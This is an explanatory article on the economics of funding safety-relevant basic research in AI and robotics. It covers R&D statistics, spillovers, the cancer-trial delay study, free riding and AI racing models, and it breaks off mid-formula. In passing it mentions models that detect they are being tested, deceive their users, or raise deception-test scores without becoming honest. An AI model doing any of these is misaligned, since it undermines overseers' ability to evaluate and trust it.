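# Whether markets alone fund safety-relevant basic research in AI and robotics

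## What safety-relevant basic research is and who pays for it

People do basic research to gain new knowledge, without a particular product in mind. In artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics, some of that knowledge helps prevent harm, such as knowledge of why a language model gives the answers it does or how a two-legged robot keeps its balance. Companies pay for most research and development in the United States, and they spend heavily on AI. But their owners expect a return, and basic research may bring that return late or to somebody else. Economists and science-policy writers disagree about whether profit-seeking investment pays for enough safety-relevant basic research, and about who should make up any shortfall.

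### Basic research, applied research and development

National statisticians classify research using the *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The manual defines basic research as work that seeks new knowledge about the foundations of phenomena without any particular application in view. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make a new product or process or to improve an old one. For example, studying how any two-legged body recovers from a push is basic research, looking for a way to keep warehouse robots upright on wet floors is applied research, and making that method run reliably on next year's model is development.

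Most research and development spending in the United States goes to development. *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, a release from the federal National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), reports that organisations spent $625 billion on development that year, $174 billion on applied research and $138 billion, or about one dollar in seven, on basic research. The estimate for 2024 is $993 billion, including $145 billion for basic research. In 2023 some businesses stopped reporting spending that did not meet the definition of research and development, so the totals for 2023 and 2024 are not fully comparable with those for earlier years.

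Research on safety can be basic research even though safety is a practical aim. The OECD's handbook has a category called "oriented" basic research, which has a direction but no specific use in view. Its example is work on energy saving that is not yet meant for any device. A scientist is also doing oriented basic research if she studies how neural networks store information and hopes somebody will one day use the answer to catch a model that deceives its users.

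### Research that bears on safety

Safety-relevant research is research whose results help people predict, prevent or limit harm from AI systems or robots. It includes research done for that purpose and general research that safety turns out to depend on.

Basic research intended to make general-purpose AI safer has a fairly settled agenda. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sorts the work into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and preparing society for failures that still occur. One of its priorities is to find tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. Behaviour alone is weak evidence about such a model, so researchers also try to interpret its internal computations.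 They trace which numbers inside the network change as it produces an answer, then alter those numbers and see whether the answer changes too.

Robots pose a more physical problem. Cutting the power stops a robot arm bolted to a factory floor, but it makes a humanoid fall over. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared several ways of controlling a humanoid during a fall and found that going limp led to the highest accelerations and joint forces. *SafeFall* (2025) trained a controller that turns the robot and extends an arm to absorb the energy. Across more than 5,000 simulated falls, the controller cut the peak force of contact with the ground by 68.3% compared with one that kept trying to walk. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) tested soft protectors on a real humanoid and found that they lowered the median impact pressure by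 42.1%, from 19.5 to 11.3 megapascals.

These teams measured stress on the robot, not injury to a person standing beside it. A gentler fall probably helps the bystander too, but manufacturers have their own reason to want one because broken robots cost them money. The work is also closer to applied than basic research because each team had a specific practical aim.

Safety also depends on more general research. A robot that rarely loses its balance seldom needs a fall controller, and a driverless car cannot brake for a pedestrian it has not detected. Many of the people who worked out balance and machine perception wanted machines that could walk and see, and their work also made those machines safer. This makes safety-relevant research hard to define. A definition limited to projects with "safety" in their titles would leave out much of the work that keeps people unharmed, while one that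 included everything that might help would cover nearly all of robotics.

The distinction is also unclear inside AI companies. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) separates capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods, from safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm. Gan adds that outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart and that genuine safety work can also advance capability. Any figure for "safety spending" therefore depends a good deal on who classified the research.

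### The economic terms

A *spillover* is a benefit from research that goes to people or firms who did not pay for it. For example, any robot maker can read *SafeFall* and train a similar controller without first paying to find out whether the idea works.

*Appropriability* is the share of a research result's value that the firm funding the research can keep. A company that discovers a cheaper way to train a model and keeps it secret has the saving to itself until a rival makes the same discovery. If it published the method, it would keep much less of the value. The OECD observes that the results of basic research usually appear in journals and are seldom sold, while businesses use secrecy or legal rights such as patents to protect what they learn. Appropriability therefore tends to be lowest for the most basic research.

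An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. In October 2026 Anthropic, a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), filed to sell shares to the public. It warned in the filing that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe, as Dina reported in *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The victims would bear any part of such a loss that the company and its insurers could not pay, and a customer's monthly bill does not include that cost.

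A *public good* is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who don't pay. A published test for hidden dangerous abilities in a model is an example, because one laboratory can run it without taking anything from the others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of whether insurers could police frontier AI, treats joint safety research by insurers or AI firms as essentially a public good. Not all safety research fits the definition. According to the same study, much AI safety research makes marginal improvements to established techniques, and a firm can keep some of these improvements to itself.

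*Commercialization lag* is the time between a discovery and the first product that can be sold from it. In the early 1980s, Marc Raibert's university laboratory had a one-legged machine that could hop and keep its balance. Boston Dynamics, which Raibert later founded, put its four-legged robot Spot on general sale in 2020. A wait this long greatly reduces what a future payment is worth to investors because they apply a *discount rate*, the yearly rate used to convert a future payment into its value today. At 10% a year, $100 due in twenty years is worth about $15 now.

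### The four payers

Businesses funded 75% of US research and development in 2024, or $743 billion, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026), a report to Congress and the president. Of that money, 99% paid for work within the business sector. Companies do a larger share of the work the closer it is to a sale. They carried out 32% of the country's basic research, 65% of its applied research (after a correction by NCSES (2026)) and 91% of its development. AAU, an association of research universities, attributes this pattern to market incentives. Its members depend partly on public grants, so it has an interest in that explanation, but the figures are consistent with it.

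Basic research made up 6% of business research and development in 2023. Businesses spent $65 billion on AI research and development that year, so if AI followed the average, about $4 billion went to basic research. The true figure could well be higher, because AI products depend directly on new methods. Safety research at a frontier AI company also takes computing time as well as money. Gan points out that safety researchers need the same chips that serve customers and train the next model, so every hour of computing they use means lost sales or slower progress.

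Investors fund companies by buying shares, and managers then decide how much of the money goes to research. National statistics therefore count the resulting spending as business money and have no line for investors. Venture capital funds, which back young firms, invested $354 billion worldwide in 2024, and 60% of it went to firms based in the United States. Single companies now raise money on a similar scale. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has taken in $141 billion. Basic research depends on how long investors will wait for a return, and money from an investor or owner willing to wait many years is called *patient capital*.

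Governments spend much less than companies on research and development overall, but more on basic research. The US federal government funded $186 billion of research and development in 2024, a quarter of what business funded. Yet it was the largest funder of basic research, with $58.8 billion or 40.6% of the total, according to *NSB Report on U.S. Science and Engineering Released Amid Dismissals* (Cobb, 2026). Business paid for 34%. The gap was far wider in 2000, when the federal share was 58% and the business share was 19% (National Science Board, 2026).

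Although the federal share fell, applying those percentages to the national totals implies that federal money for basic research rose from about $24 billion in 2000 to $59 billion in 2024, before inflation, while business money rose from about $8 billion to $49 billion. Both sides of the argument can use these numbers, since companies pay for a good deal of basic research but the federal government is still the largest single funder. All the figures predate the latest disruptions to federal research funding.

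Donors, meaning foundations and wealthy individuals, are a smaller but significant source of funding. The Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* (2026) puts philanthropic support for basic and applied research at US universities and nonprofit institutes at $27.0 billion in 2024, compared with $63.3 billion from the federal government. Philanthropy provided 21% of all support for this research. Donors need no return and can in principle wait as long for results as a government can.

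Some companies have something in common with both investors and donors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. This reference calls such firms mission-bound companies.

The national figures break down research funding by type of research and by payer, but not by whether the research bears on safety, so they include no total for safety-relevant basic research.

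### What the question is

Markets fund some of this research. The dispute is over whether they fund as much as its value to everyone would justify, and a large private budget does not settle that. Suppose a study of balance would cost a robot maker $10 million. It would earn the company $6 million through better robots and bring rivals, customers and passers-by another $20 million in total. The study is worth $26 million, but a company that considers only its own profit would turn it down, even if it spends a billion dollars a year on other research.

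A small budget does not prove a shortfall either, since some research is not worth its cost to anyone. Showing that markets spend too little requires an estimate of what the missing research would be worth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) provides one for the most extreme harm, human extinction. It calculates the largest fixed fraction of their consumption that people should be willing to give up every year to eliminate the danger from AI. The resulting fractions are very high, while actual spending on AI safety is close to zero percent of world output, so the paper calls the underinvestment "colossal". The size of the gap depends on assumed odds of catastrophe that nobody can measure, and on the assumption that spending would remove the danger. The estimate also has little bearing on whether anybody should pay for another study of balance.

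Proving that there is a funding shortfall would not settle who should fill it. Public money can cause *crowding out*, replacing private spending that would have happened anyway, so that society pays without getting more research.

Three views compete:

- **The state must pay.** Markets underfund safety-relevant basic research because too much of its value goes to others or arrives too late, so governments have to pay for what companies leave undone.
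- **Private money is enough.** Companies need safe products in order to sell them, and they now have so much money for research that the important work will get done without public help.
- **Donors and mission-bound companies can fill the gap.** Markets do leave research unfunded, but people and firms with aims beyond profit can pay for it, and with less delay than a government.

Each of these views could be right under some set of facts, so we can't choose between them by theory alone. The answer depends on four factual questions. Does slow research survive when corporate owners change or lose patience? Do safety teams inside AI companies last once they compete with products for money and computing power? Do companies study the questions that matter to outsiders as well as those that matter to their customers? Does public money add research, or does it pay for work that companies would have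 done anyway?

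## The case that markets pay for too little

The argument that governments must pay for basic research is older than the AI industry. It holds that a company pays the whole cost of a research project and bears the risk of failure, but keeps only part of the benefit and may wait many years for it. Safety research adds another difficulty, because much of its benefit is preventing harm to people who never buy anything from the company.

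### Spillovers and risk

Richard Nelson, an economist then at the RAND Corporation, set out the problem of spillovers in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). He measured the social value of research by the present value of its benefits, and its social cost by what the same people and equipment would have produced elsewhere. Society gains from more research as long as the next dollar spent brings more than a dollar of benefit, whoever receives it. A company stops spending sooner, when the next dollar would bring it less than a dollar.

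The gap is wide for basic research because nobody can tell in advance who will find the results useful. Nelson's example was Louis Pasteur's work on chicken cholera. Pasteur accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain of the disease, and they fell ill and recovered. When he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them, they stayed healthy, and he changed the direction of his research to find out why. A company that had hired him to answer the original question might have had no use for the new answer.

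Nelson inferred that companies with a wide range of products are the most likely to fund basic research, since they can use more of its unexpected results. This suggests that today's large technology companies are relatively likely to fund it. But Nelson also thought that a country that left basic research to business would have to accept very large firms with near-monopolies in several markets.

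*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives three reasons why a competitive economy invests too little in research: research is risky, the company that pays for it can keep only part of the value, and any number of people can use a result once it exists.

Some research goes unfunded even though it would pay for itself on average, because companies cannot fully pass the risk of failure to others. Arrow reasoned that in an ideal economy, they could do this by trading contracts that paid out under any possible turn of events. Real insurers do not cover failed research because an insured researcher has less reason to succeed. Shareholders can spread their risk by owning small parts of many companies, but managers then receive less than the full reward for good decisions. A large corporation can insure itself by running many small projects, which Arrow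 considered only a partial solution.

Information is also hard to sell. A buyer doesn't know what a discovery is worth until she has seen it, and by then she has it for nothing. Patents help, but they cover only a small part of what a discovery makes possible. Arrow imagined elaborate tests showing that a certain metal resists high heat. The tests benefit everyone who uses the metal for that property, another inventor who goes on to examine chemically related metals, and the people who use that inventor's findings. No workable patent law could make all of them pay. Secrets also leak, because using information tends to reveal part of it and employees take what they know to their next job.

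Even if a company managed to keep its discovery to itself, society would lose in another way. Passing on knowledge costs almost nothing, so any price above that cost keeps away some people who would have benefited. A price of zero would solve this but would give the company no reason to do the research.

These problems are worst for basic research because its results are used mainly in further research. Arrow concluded that underinvestment "will be greater for more basic research". For example, the first people to use an explanation of how neural networks store facts would be other researchers, many of them at rival companies. Albuquerque wrote in *Apresentação* (2008), an introduction to a reprint of Nelson's paper, that Arrow and Nelson both expected too little basic research if it depended on private firms alone. Arrow proposed funding by the government "or some other agency not governed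 by profit-and-loss criteria". Such an agency could be a foundation or a university, so his argument against relying on markets does not by itself favour the state over donors.

Arrow was less hopeful than Nelson about dominant companies. A monopolist that earns $100 million a year and could earn $130 million with a new invention gains only $30 million a year from it. An outside inventor who could license the same invention to a competitive industry might collect the whole $130 million. Arrow acknowledged that a dominant company may be better able to keep the value of a discovery, but it also has more to lose from replacing its own products.

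Companies do pay for some basic research. Such research helps them spot new lines of business and understand what others have discovered, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Research Council study of government support for American computing. Nelson took the existence of corporate basic research as evidence that society should spend more. If a company keeps spending until its last dollar brings back exactly a dollar, and that dollar also benefits outsiders, then society would gain from spending one more. The inference holds only if public laboratories can do equivalent work at no greater cost, and Nelson conceded that it was not airtight because public and private research are not interchangeable.

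Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, stood by most of the original argument but changed several parts of it. In 1959 Nelson had assumed that nobody could patent a fact of nature. But an American court had already ruled, early in the twentieth century, that purified adrenaline was patentable because it never occurs pure in nature. Companies later used similar reasoning to patent isolated genes and proteins. Some owners of basic research could therefore keep more of its value than Nelson had supposed, and some used their patents to shut competing researchers out. (The US Supreme Court narrowed this route in 2013, when it rejected patents on isolated natural DNA.)

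Nelson had also come to believe that much basic research begins with a practical puzzle. At Bell Laboratories, William Shockley's team built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and the puzzle led Shockley to new physics. Nelson put computer science among the fields that seek deep understanding for practical purposes. This somewhat weakens the case for public funding, because companies are more likely to pay to explain something they already own.

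### Delay

Delay adds to the problem of spillovers if a company discounts the future more heavily than society does.

Suppose a project costs $100 million now and yields $600 million of benefit in year T. The company keeps 40% of the benefit, or $240 million, and discounts it at 15% a year. Society counts the full $600 million and discounts it at 3% a year. The company's share is worth $240 million ÷ 1.15ᵀ today, and the whole benefit is worth $600 million ÷ 1.03ᵀ.

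| Years until the benefit arrives | Company's share, valued today | Whole benefit, valued today | Does the company invest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $158 million | $549 million | Yes |
| 6 | $104 million | $502 million | Yes |
| 10 | $59 million | $446 million | No |
| 20 | $15 million | $332 million | No |

The company will wait at most about 6.3 years for the project's benefit, but society would gain from the project even if the benefit took 60 years to arrive.

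The ten-year project fails because the company both loses much of the benefit to spillovers and discounts future returns heavily. With only one of these problems, it would invest. If it discounted at 15% but kept the whole benefit, it would value the project at $148 million. If it kept 40% of the benefit but discounted at 3%, its share would be worth $179 million.

Economists disagree about the right discount rate for society, and 3% is towards the low end. If the payoff takes ten years, the choice hardly matters, because the whole benefit is worth more than its cost at any rate below 19.6%. If it takes twenty years, the limit falls to 9.4%, so someone who thought society should discount at 10% would agree with the company's decision. The example also treats the payoff as certain. A chance of failure would reduce both valuations in the same proportion and shorten how long either the company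 or society should be willing to wait.

Companies may have good reasons for a high rate, such as the cost of raising money. But managers may also favour results that soon show up in profits or the share price, and owners can lose patience, as Google did with its robotics companies.

### Evidence from cancer trials

Research that companies decided against is hard to observe. A project could be missing because companies were impatient, but also because nobody wanted the product or the science was too difficult. Budish, Roin and Williams (2013), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, found a way to study the problem in cancer medicine. A company that wants to sell a cancer drug must usually show that it helps patients live longer. A trial can show this quickly if the patients would otherwise die within months, but it takes many years if most of them would live for a decade anyway.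 Survival rates therefore indicate how long it would take to bring a drug to market, even for drugs that nobody developed.

Their model has two sources of bias against slow projects. Companies may discount the future more heavily than society does, and patents run for a fixed term, usually 20 years from filing. Drug companies file before clinical trials begin because waiting would risk losing the patent to a competitor. Each year of trials then uses up a year of protected sales.

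The company invests if its yearly profit under patent, multiplied by the "effective monopoly life" of the drug, is at least as large as the cost of bringing the drug to market. Effective monopoly life (EML) is the expected number of years of protected sales, discounted at the company's rate. Society should invest if the drug's yearly social value, multiplied by its "effective total life", is at least as large as the same cost. Effective total life (ETL) counts all the years in which the drug is useful and discounts them at society's rate. In symbols:

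EML = p × [(ηδ)ᴸ − (ηδ)ᴺ] ÷ (1 − ηδ)

ETL = p × δᴸ ÷ (1 − δ)

Here p is the chance of success, L is the commercialization lag and N is the length of the patent. The first formula applies only when N is greater than L. The factor δ converts next year's benefit into today's value and allows for the risk that something better replaces the drug, while η equals 1 for a company as patient as society and is lower for a less patient one. As the lag grows, EML falls faster than ETL. Once the lag reaches the patent term, EML is zero, no matter how long the drug would be useful.

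Patents produce this effect even when the company is perfectly patient. With a 20-year patent, a 3% discount rate and no risk of replacement, protected sales would cover about 40% of the drug's discounted useful life after a three-year lag. After an 18-year lag they would cover about 6%. (A 1984 American law gives some drugs up to five extra years of patent protection, which reduces the difference without removing it.)

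Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 illustrate the pattern. Cougar Biotechnology, a private firm, funded a trial of a treatment for cancer that had spread to other parts of the body. The trial followed patients for a median of 12.8 months, took three years and found a gain of 3.9 months of life. The National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, funded a trial of a treatment for cancer still confined to the prostate. That trial followed patients for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years.

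Budish and colleagues then compared the number of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival rates. About 10% of patients whose cancer had spread widely survived five years, and nearly 12,000 trials were open to them. When cancer had spread only to nearby tissue, around 50% survived five years, and there were about 10,000 trials. When it had not spread, about 70% survived, and there were just over 6,000 trials. More than 17,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had returned, a group with poor prospects, while fewer than 500 aimed to prevent cancer. Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients made little difference.

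Early cancers might attract fewer trials because they are scientifically harder to treat. To check this, Budish and colleagues used *surrogate endpoints*, which are early measurements that regulators accept in place of survival. For leukaemia, doctors can count blood cells to see whether a drug is working, so a trial can finish quickly even if patients live for years. Regulators used surrogate endpoints for 92% of the blood cancer drug approvals in the sample, compared with 53% for other cancers.

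Among blood cancers, those with longer survival did not have fewer trials. Blood cancers had about 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. Ease of study alone would not explain this difference, because the deadliest blood cancers did not have more trials than other equally deadly cancers. The extra trials were for blood cancers where a surrogate endpoint would save time. From this comparison, Budish and colleagues estimated that adding a year to the lag reduces research investment by 7% to 23%.

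Even a patient government would prefer the quicker of two otherwise equal projects, so companies' response to delay does not prove that their choices are bad for society. Budish and colleagues therefore compared public with private trials. Where the five-year survival rate was ten percentage points higher, there were 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials, and the drop was 4.4 percentage points larger for privately funded trials. Among trials with a known sponsor, essentially all of the roughly 120 that lasted more than 20 years had public funding. All six drugs that American regulators had approved for preventing cancer relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

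The public-private comparison is incomplete because about half the trials had no recorded sponsor. Public agencies may also choose long trials because companies avoid them, in which case part of the difference reflects the government's response. That would still imply that companies leave out some slow research that is worth doing.

Budish and colleagues estimated that if trials for other cancers had been as quick as those for blood cancers, American patients diagnosed in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life in total. With each year valued at $100,000, the loss from long lags comes to $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. This is more than the loss from private underinvestment, because faster trials would have helped patients even if companies had been as patient as society.

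### What carries over to AI

Patents matter less in computing than in pharmaceuticals, as the National Research Council noted, so part of the cancer result may not apply to AI. Budish and colleagues could not tell how much of the bias came from patents and how much from impatience. Their result would be weak evidence about AI companies if patents caused nearly all of the bias, but if impatience caused a large part, AI companies should show the same bias, because their managers and investors also discount the future.

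AI companies that do not rely on patents can keep their methods secret, but secrecy also protects them less the longer they must wait to sell a product. If rivals have a 20% chance each year of discovering a company's secret method, perhaps by hiring one of its researchers, the secret has a 51% chance of lasting three years and an 11% chance of lasting ten. When the secret gets out, the company loses its advantage, though society loses nothing and may well gain. The company therefore has an additional reason to prefer research that it can sell soon, and it weighs projects just as an impatient firm does in the cancer model.

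The comparison has other limits. Clinical trials test products that have already been invented, so they count as development or applied research. The cancer study is good evidence that delay discourages private investment, but it does not measure whether companies neglect basic research. Biology and regulators determine how long a cancer trial takes, but an AI company may be able to turn a finding about language models into a product within months, in which case delay would not discourage investment. The argument applies better to robotics, where companies have to build, break and rebuild machines, and to research on dangers that more capable systems may pose years from now.

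In AI safety, the counterpart of a surrogate endpoint would be a quick test for whether a model would deceive its users. A reliable test could let a company show that a safety method works without waiting for years of experience with the model, but a poor one would encourage the wrong research. Levels of a protein called PSA tend to rise with the extent of prostate cancer, yet a drug that lowers PSA may not help patients live longer. Similarly, a training method could improve a model's score on a deception test without making it more honest.

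Someone also has to pay to find out which tests are reliable. The US government funded the long-running Framingham Heart Study, which identified high blood pressure and high cholesterol as major risk factors for heart disease. Drug companies could then test heart drugs by measuring blood pressure or cholesterol. Budish and colleagues pointed out that a single company would have had little reason to fund such work, because most of the benefit would have gone to other firms.

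### Harm to outsiders

Suppose a method for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models would cost $120 million to develop. Five AI companies would each gain $50 million from having fewer failures and lawsuits, and the public would avoid $2 billion of harm. Once somebody publishes the method, everyone can use it.

The total benefit is $2.25 billion, nearly nineteen times the cost. Yet each company would lose $70 million by paying for the method alone. In general, a company will pay for a public good by itself only if its own benefit exceeds the full cost, while society should want the good if everyone's combined benefit exceeds the cost.

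If all five companies split the cost, each would pay $24 million and come out $26 million ahead. But a company that refused to pay while the other four went ahead would gain the full $50 million, so each has a reason to hold back and hope the others pay. Economists call this *free riding*. As few as three companies could fund the project profitably, at $40 million each, but it might stall while each company waited for others to commit.

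Even together, the companies would have no reason to develop the method if it cost $300 million, because their combined benefit is only $250 million. They would not count the $2 billion of harm the public would avoid unless courts, regulators or customers made them pay for that harm or rewarded them for preventing it.

Free riding also happens between countries. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions, compares AI safety with a stable climate and the eradication of disease. A government that pays for safety research also protects people in other countries, so each government may hope another will pay. The paper bases this conclusion on economic theory and experience in other fields, and does not estimate the size of the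 shortfall in AI safety.

One country or company can sometimes gain enough from a public good to provide it alone. Blomquist and colleagues called such a participant a "privileged group", which is an established term. If one of the five companies in the example stood to gain $130 million from the detection method, it would develop the method even if the others paid nothing. A company with a very large market share could be in that position, and so could a government whose citizens had the most to lose.

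### Racing

Competition can also make companies spend too much on research. The National Research Council described several ways. A company may redesign a product to take a rival's customers while improving it only slightly. Many companies may duplicate one another's work in pursuit of the same large reward. A company may also pay heavily to launch a product six months early, even though customers would lose little by waiting. The Council judged that these effects probably do not outweigh the general tendency to underinvest, but they influence where the money goes. In AI, a race to build stronger models could raise total research spending and still leave less time and money for safety.

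In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race of this kind. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which the researchers assumed would be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team starts with a certain level of capability and chooses how many precautions to take. Taking fewer speeds up its work but makes a disaster more likely if it wins. The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

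A simplified race between two teams illustrates the pressure. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. The leading team is ahead by 0.2, so the other team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level more than 0.2 lower. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0.

If the teams are enemies, each values a safe victory by the other at 0, the same as a disaster. The trailing team will then overtake whenever it can do so with any safety left. To stay in front, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If each team instead values the other's safe victory at 0.6, the trailing team will let the leader win as long as the leader's safety level is no higher than 0.5, because overtaking would be too risky to be worth the prize. The leader can therefore choose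 0.5, and the risk falls to 50%. If each team values the other's safe victory at 0.8, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

*Racing to the precipice* reports that hostility between teams can also raise the risk of disaster in the full model, as can adding teams. Both effects are stronger when taking risks matters more than skill in deciding who wins. More surprisingly, the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. One possible reason, based on the two-team race, is that if a team knows exactly how far behind it is, it also knows how much caution it must give up to take the lead.

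The outcome is bad even though a disaster would hurt the racing teams too. Each team would prefer that all of them slow down, but a team that slows down alone may only let a less careful rival win. The problem is worse for society as a whole, because people outside the race bear part of the danger and have no say in how much care the teams take.

According to the EA Forum's *ai race* entry, the model applies to any technology if the first developer gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and can speed up by relaxing precautions. If several companies can share the market, they lose less by coming second, and the pressure to cut corners weakens. Customers who insist on safe products can even give careful companies an advantage. The model concerns precautions during development, so it does not directly predict how much companies will spend on basic research. It does suggest that such research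 would be valuable, because a discovery that made precautions quicker to take would reduce what a careful team gives up. If the team published the discovery, its rivals could be more careful too.

### Reservations about the public-good label

Blomquist and colleagues had reservations about treating AI safety as a global public good. Calling it everybody's responsibility could make it easier for the leading companies and governments to avoid their own. A robot maker that releases a dangerous machine should not be able to blame the world for underfunding research on robot balance. The label could also hide disagreements about fairness. A few countries build the most capable AI systems, while many others mainly use them. Safety rules written by the countries that build these systems could make it harder for poorer countries to use AI to reduce poverty.

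A third reservation is that a public good should be open to everyone, but some safety research may be unsafe to share. Some of this research also makes AI systems more capable, and some requires highly capable systems, so publishing it could spread abilities with military uses. A company or government might then have a legitimate reason to withhold a safety result from others who need it.

Companies have a commercial reason to develop a safety method if it also makes a model more reliable at its ordinary work, because customers may pay more for the model. The free-rider argument is therefore strongest for research that protects outsiders without improving the product.

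## The case that private money is enough

People who would leave basic research to private funding point out that companies do it at their own expense and often publish what they find, which is hard to reconcile with Nelson's and Arrow's argument. They argue that companies gain more from research than the theory of spillovers implies. In AI, they can add that customers want safe products and that investors have put billions of dollars into laboratories with nothing to sell.

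### Why companies do basic research

Rosenberg (1990), in *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, identifies the advantage of moving first as one motive. A company that understands a new field before its rivals can be the first to sell a product based on it. By the time the rivals catch up, the company may have loyal customers and years of manufacturing experience, so it can profit from a discovery that it does not own.

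Companies also make basic discoveries without planning to. In the 1960s Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were trying to remove noise from a radio antenna at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly. The noise turned out to be radiation left over from the early universe, and the discovery won them a Nobel Prize. An AI company that investigates why its model invents quotations might likewise learn something general about how models store facts.

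AcaWiki's summary of Rosenberg's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* lists further motives. Taking part in research may be the best way to keep up with a scientific community, and it can show a government buyer that a company is competent. But Rosenberg was explaining why companies do some basic research, not arguing that they do enough. He noted the widely held view that society gains more from basic research than the companies that do it. He also noted that American taxpayers were then funding about two-thirds of it.

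The management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal developed the point about keeping up in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). The title is their term for a company's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. This ability depends on what the company's staff already know. They cited an experiment in which students who had learned the programming language Pascal found it much easier to learn another, LISP. A company may therefore do basic research mainly to understand other people's discoveries, or to respond quickly when a competitor makes one.

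This can change whether a project is worth paying for. Take the robot maker that would earn only $6 million from a $10 million study of balance. Suppose other laboratories publish work on balance that would be worth $50 million to the company if its engineers could use all of it, and the study raises the share they can use from 30% to 40%. The company gains another $5 million, for a total of $11 million, so the study pays for itself.

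Spillovers can encourage research, because a company has more to gain from research that helps it understand its rivals' knowledge when more of that knowledge leaks out. Cohen and Levinthal tested this with data on more than 1,300 lines of business. In two of the four industries they examined separately, chemicals and electrical equipment, companies spent a larger share of sales on research and development where knowledge leaked more easily. The result fell just short of statistical significance under another method, and it covers all research and development, most of which is not basic.

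Cohen and Levinthal doubted that companies invest the right amount in absorptive capacity, since its benefits are indirect and hard to see. They expected companies to neglect it most in fields unrelated to their current work, where the investment might not occur to them. An AI company has good reason to follow research on training methods, but less reason to build expertise in, for example, how a power grid would fail if thousands of AI agents made the same mistake at once.

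Large companies also get scientific knowledge from outside their own laboratories. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem*, reported that basic and applied research together fell from 28% of American corporate research and development in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015. Companies' patents cited fewer of their own scientific papers and more papers by outsiders. Arora and colleagues suggested that universities and the start-ups they produced had become an attractive alternative to corporate laboratories. In their model, large companies may once have done more internal research than was best for society and may now do too little.

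Companies' total research spending grew even as the share fell, and business funding for basic research has risen severalfold since 2000. But if companies rely more on university science, and governments pay for much of it, their success is weak evidence that private money alone would be enough.

### Kealey's case against state funding

Terence Kealey, a biochemist and adjunct scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute, goes further than Rosenberg or Cohen and Levinthal, arguing that industrial countries grew rich without state funding for science. In *Innovative Economic Growth* (2020), he and the economist Martin Ricketts point out that Britain led the Industrial Revolution while its government left civil research to the market. The United States overtook Britain in income per person around 1890 with a similar policy, and began funding research on a large scale only during the Second World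 War. France and the German states funded research systematically, yet both were still poorer per person than Britain or the United States in 1914 and 1939.

This history is less favourable to private funding than it first appears. Arora and colleagues described American universities before the Second World War as dependent on money from state governments as well as industry. Those universities lagged well behind the best in Europe, where most of America's leading scientists had trained. An American company that hired a chemist from a German university benefited from German public spending. Income per person also depends on natural resources, market size and much else, so a comparison of four countries cannot isolate the effect of science policy.

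Kealey's critics usually reply that discoveries are public goods, which companies would rather use than pay for. *Modelling science as a contribution good* (Kealey and Ricketts, 2014) argues that this misdescribes science. Much scientific knowledge is *tacit*, meaning that people learn it by doing research and talking to other researchers, not from published papers alone. The paper cites a study of 48 products that companies copied from others in the 1970s. On average, copying cost 65% as much as the original invention and took 70% as long. The paper also cites a sociologist who interviewed scientists building a new type of laser and found nobody who had succeeded using written instructions alone. Laboratories that already had the laser preferred to help visitors who could offer information in return.

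They therefore modelled science as a *contribution good*, which any number of contributors can share but non-contributors cannot use. To see how this changes companies' choices, suppose two companies each decide whether to do research costing $10 million. If one does it, the results are worth $6 million to any company able to use them. If both do it, the combined results are worth $15 million to each. The table shows one company's profit or loss.

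| Company's choice | The other company does research | The other company does none |
|---|---|---|
| Do research | $5 million | −$4 million |
| Do none, when anyone can use the results | $6 million | $0 |
| Do none, when only contributors can use the results | $0 | $0 |

When anyone can use the results of research, each of two companies does better by doing none, whatever the other does. Neither does any, although both would gain if both did. If only contributors can use the results, each company wants to do research as long as the other does, but each may wait because it doubts the other's commitment. Kealey and Ricketts call this a problem of critical mass rather than free riding.

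Real science lies between these extremes. Let *c* be the cost of the research, H(1) the value of one company's results, H(2) the value of both companies' results, and θ the share of the value that a non-contributor can use. If the other company is certain to do research, joining in is better than free riding when

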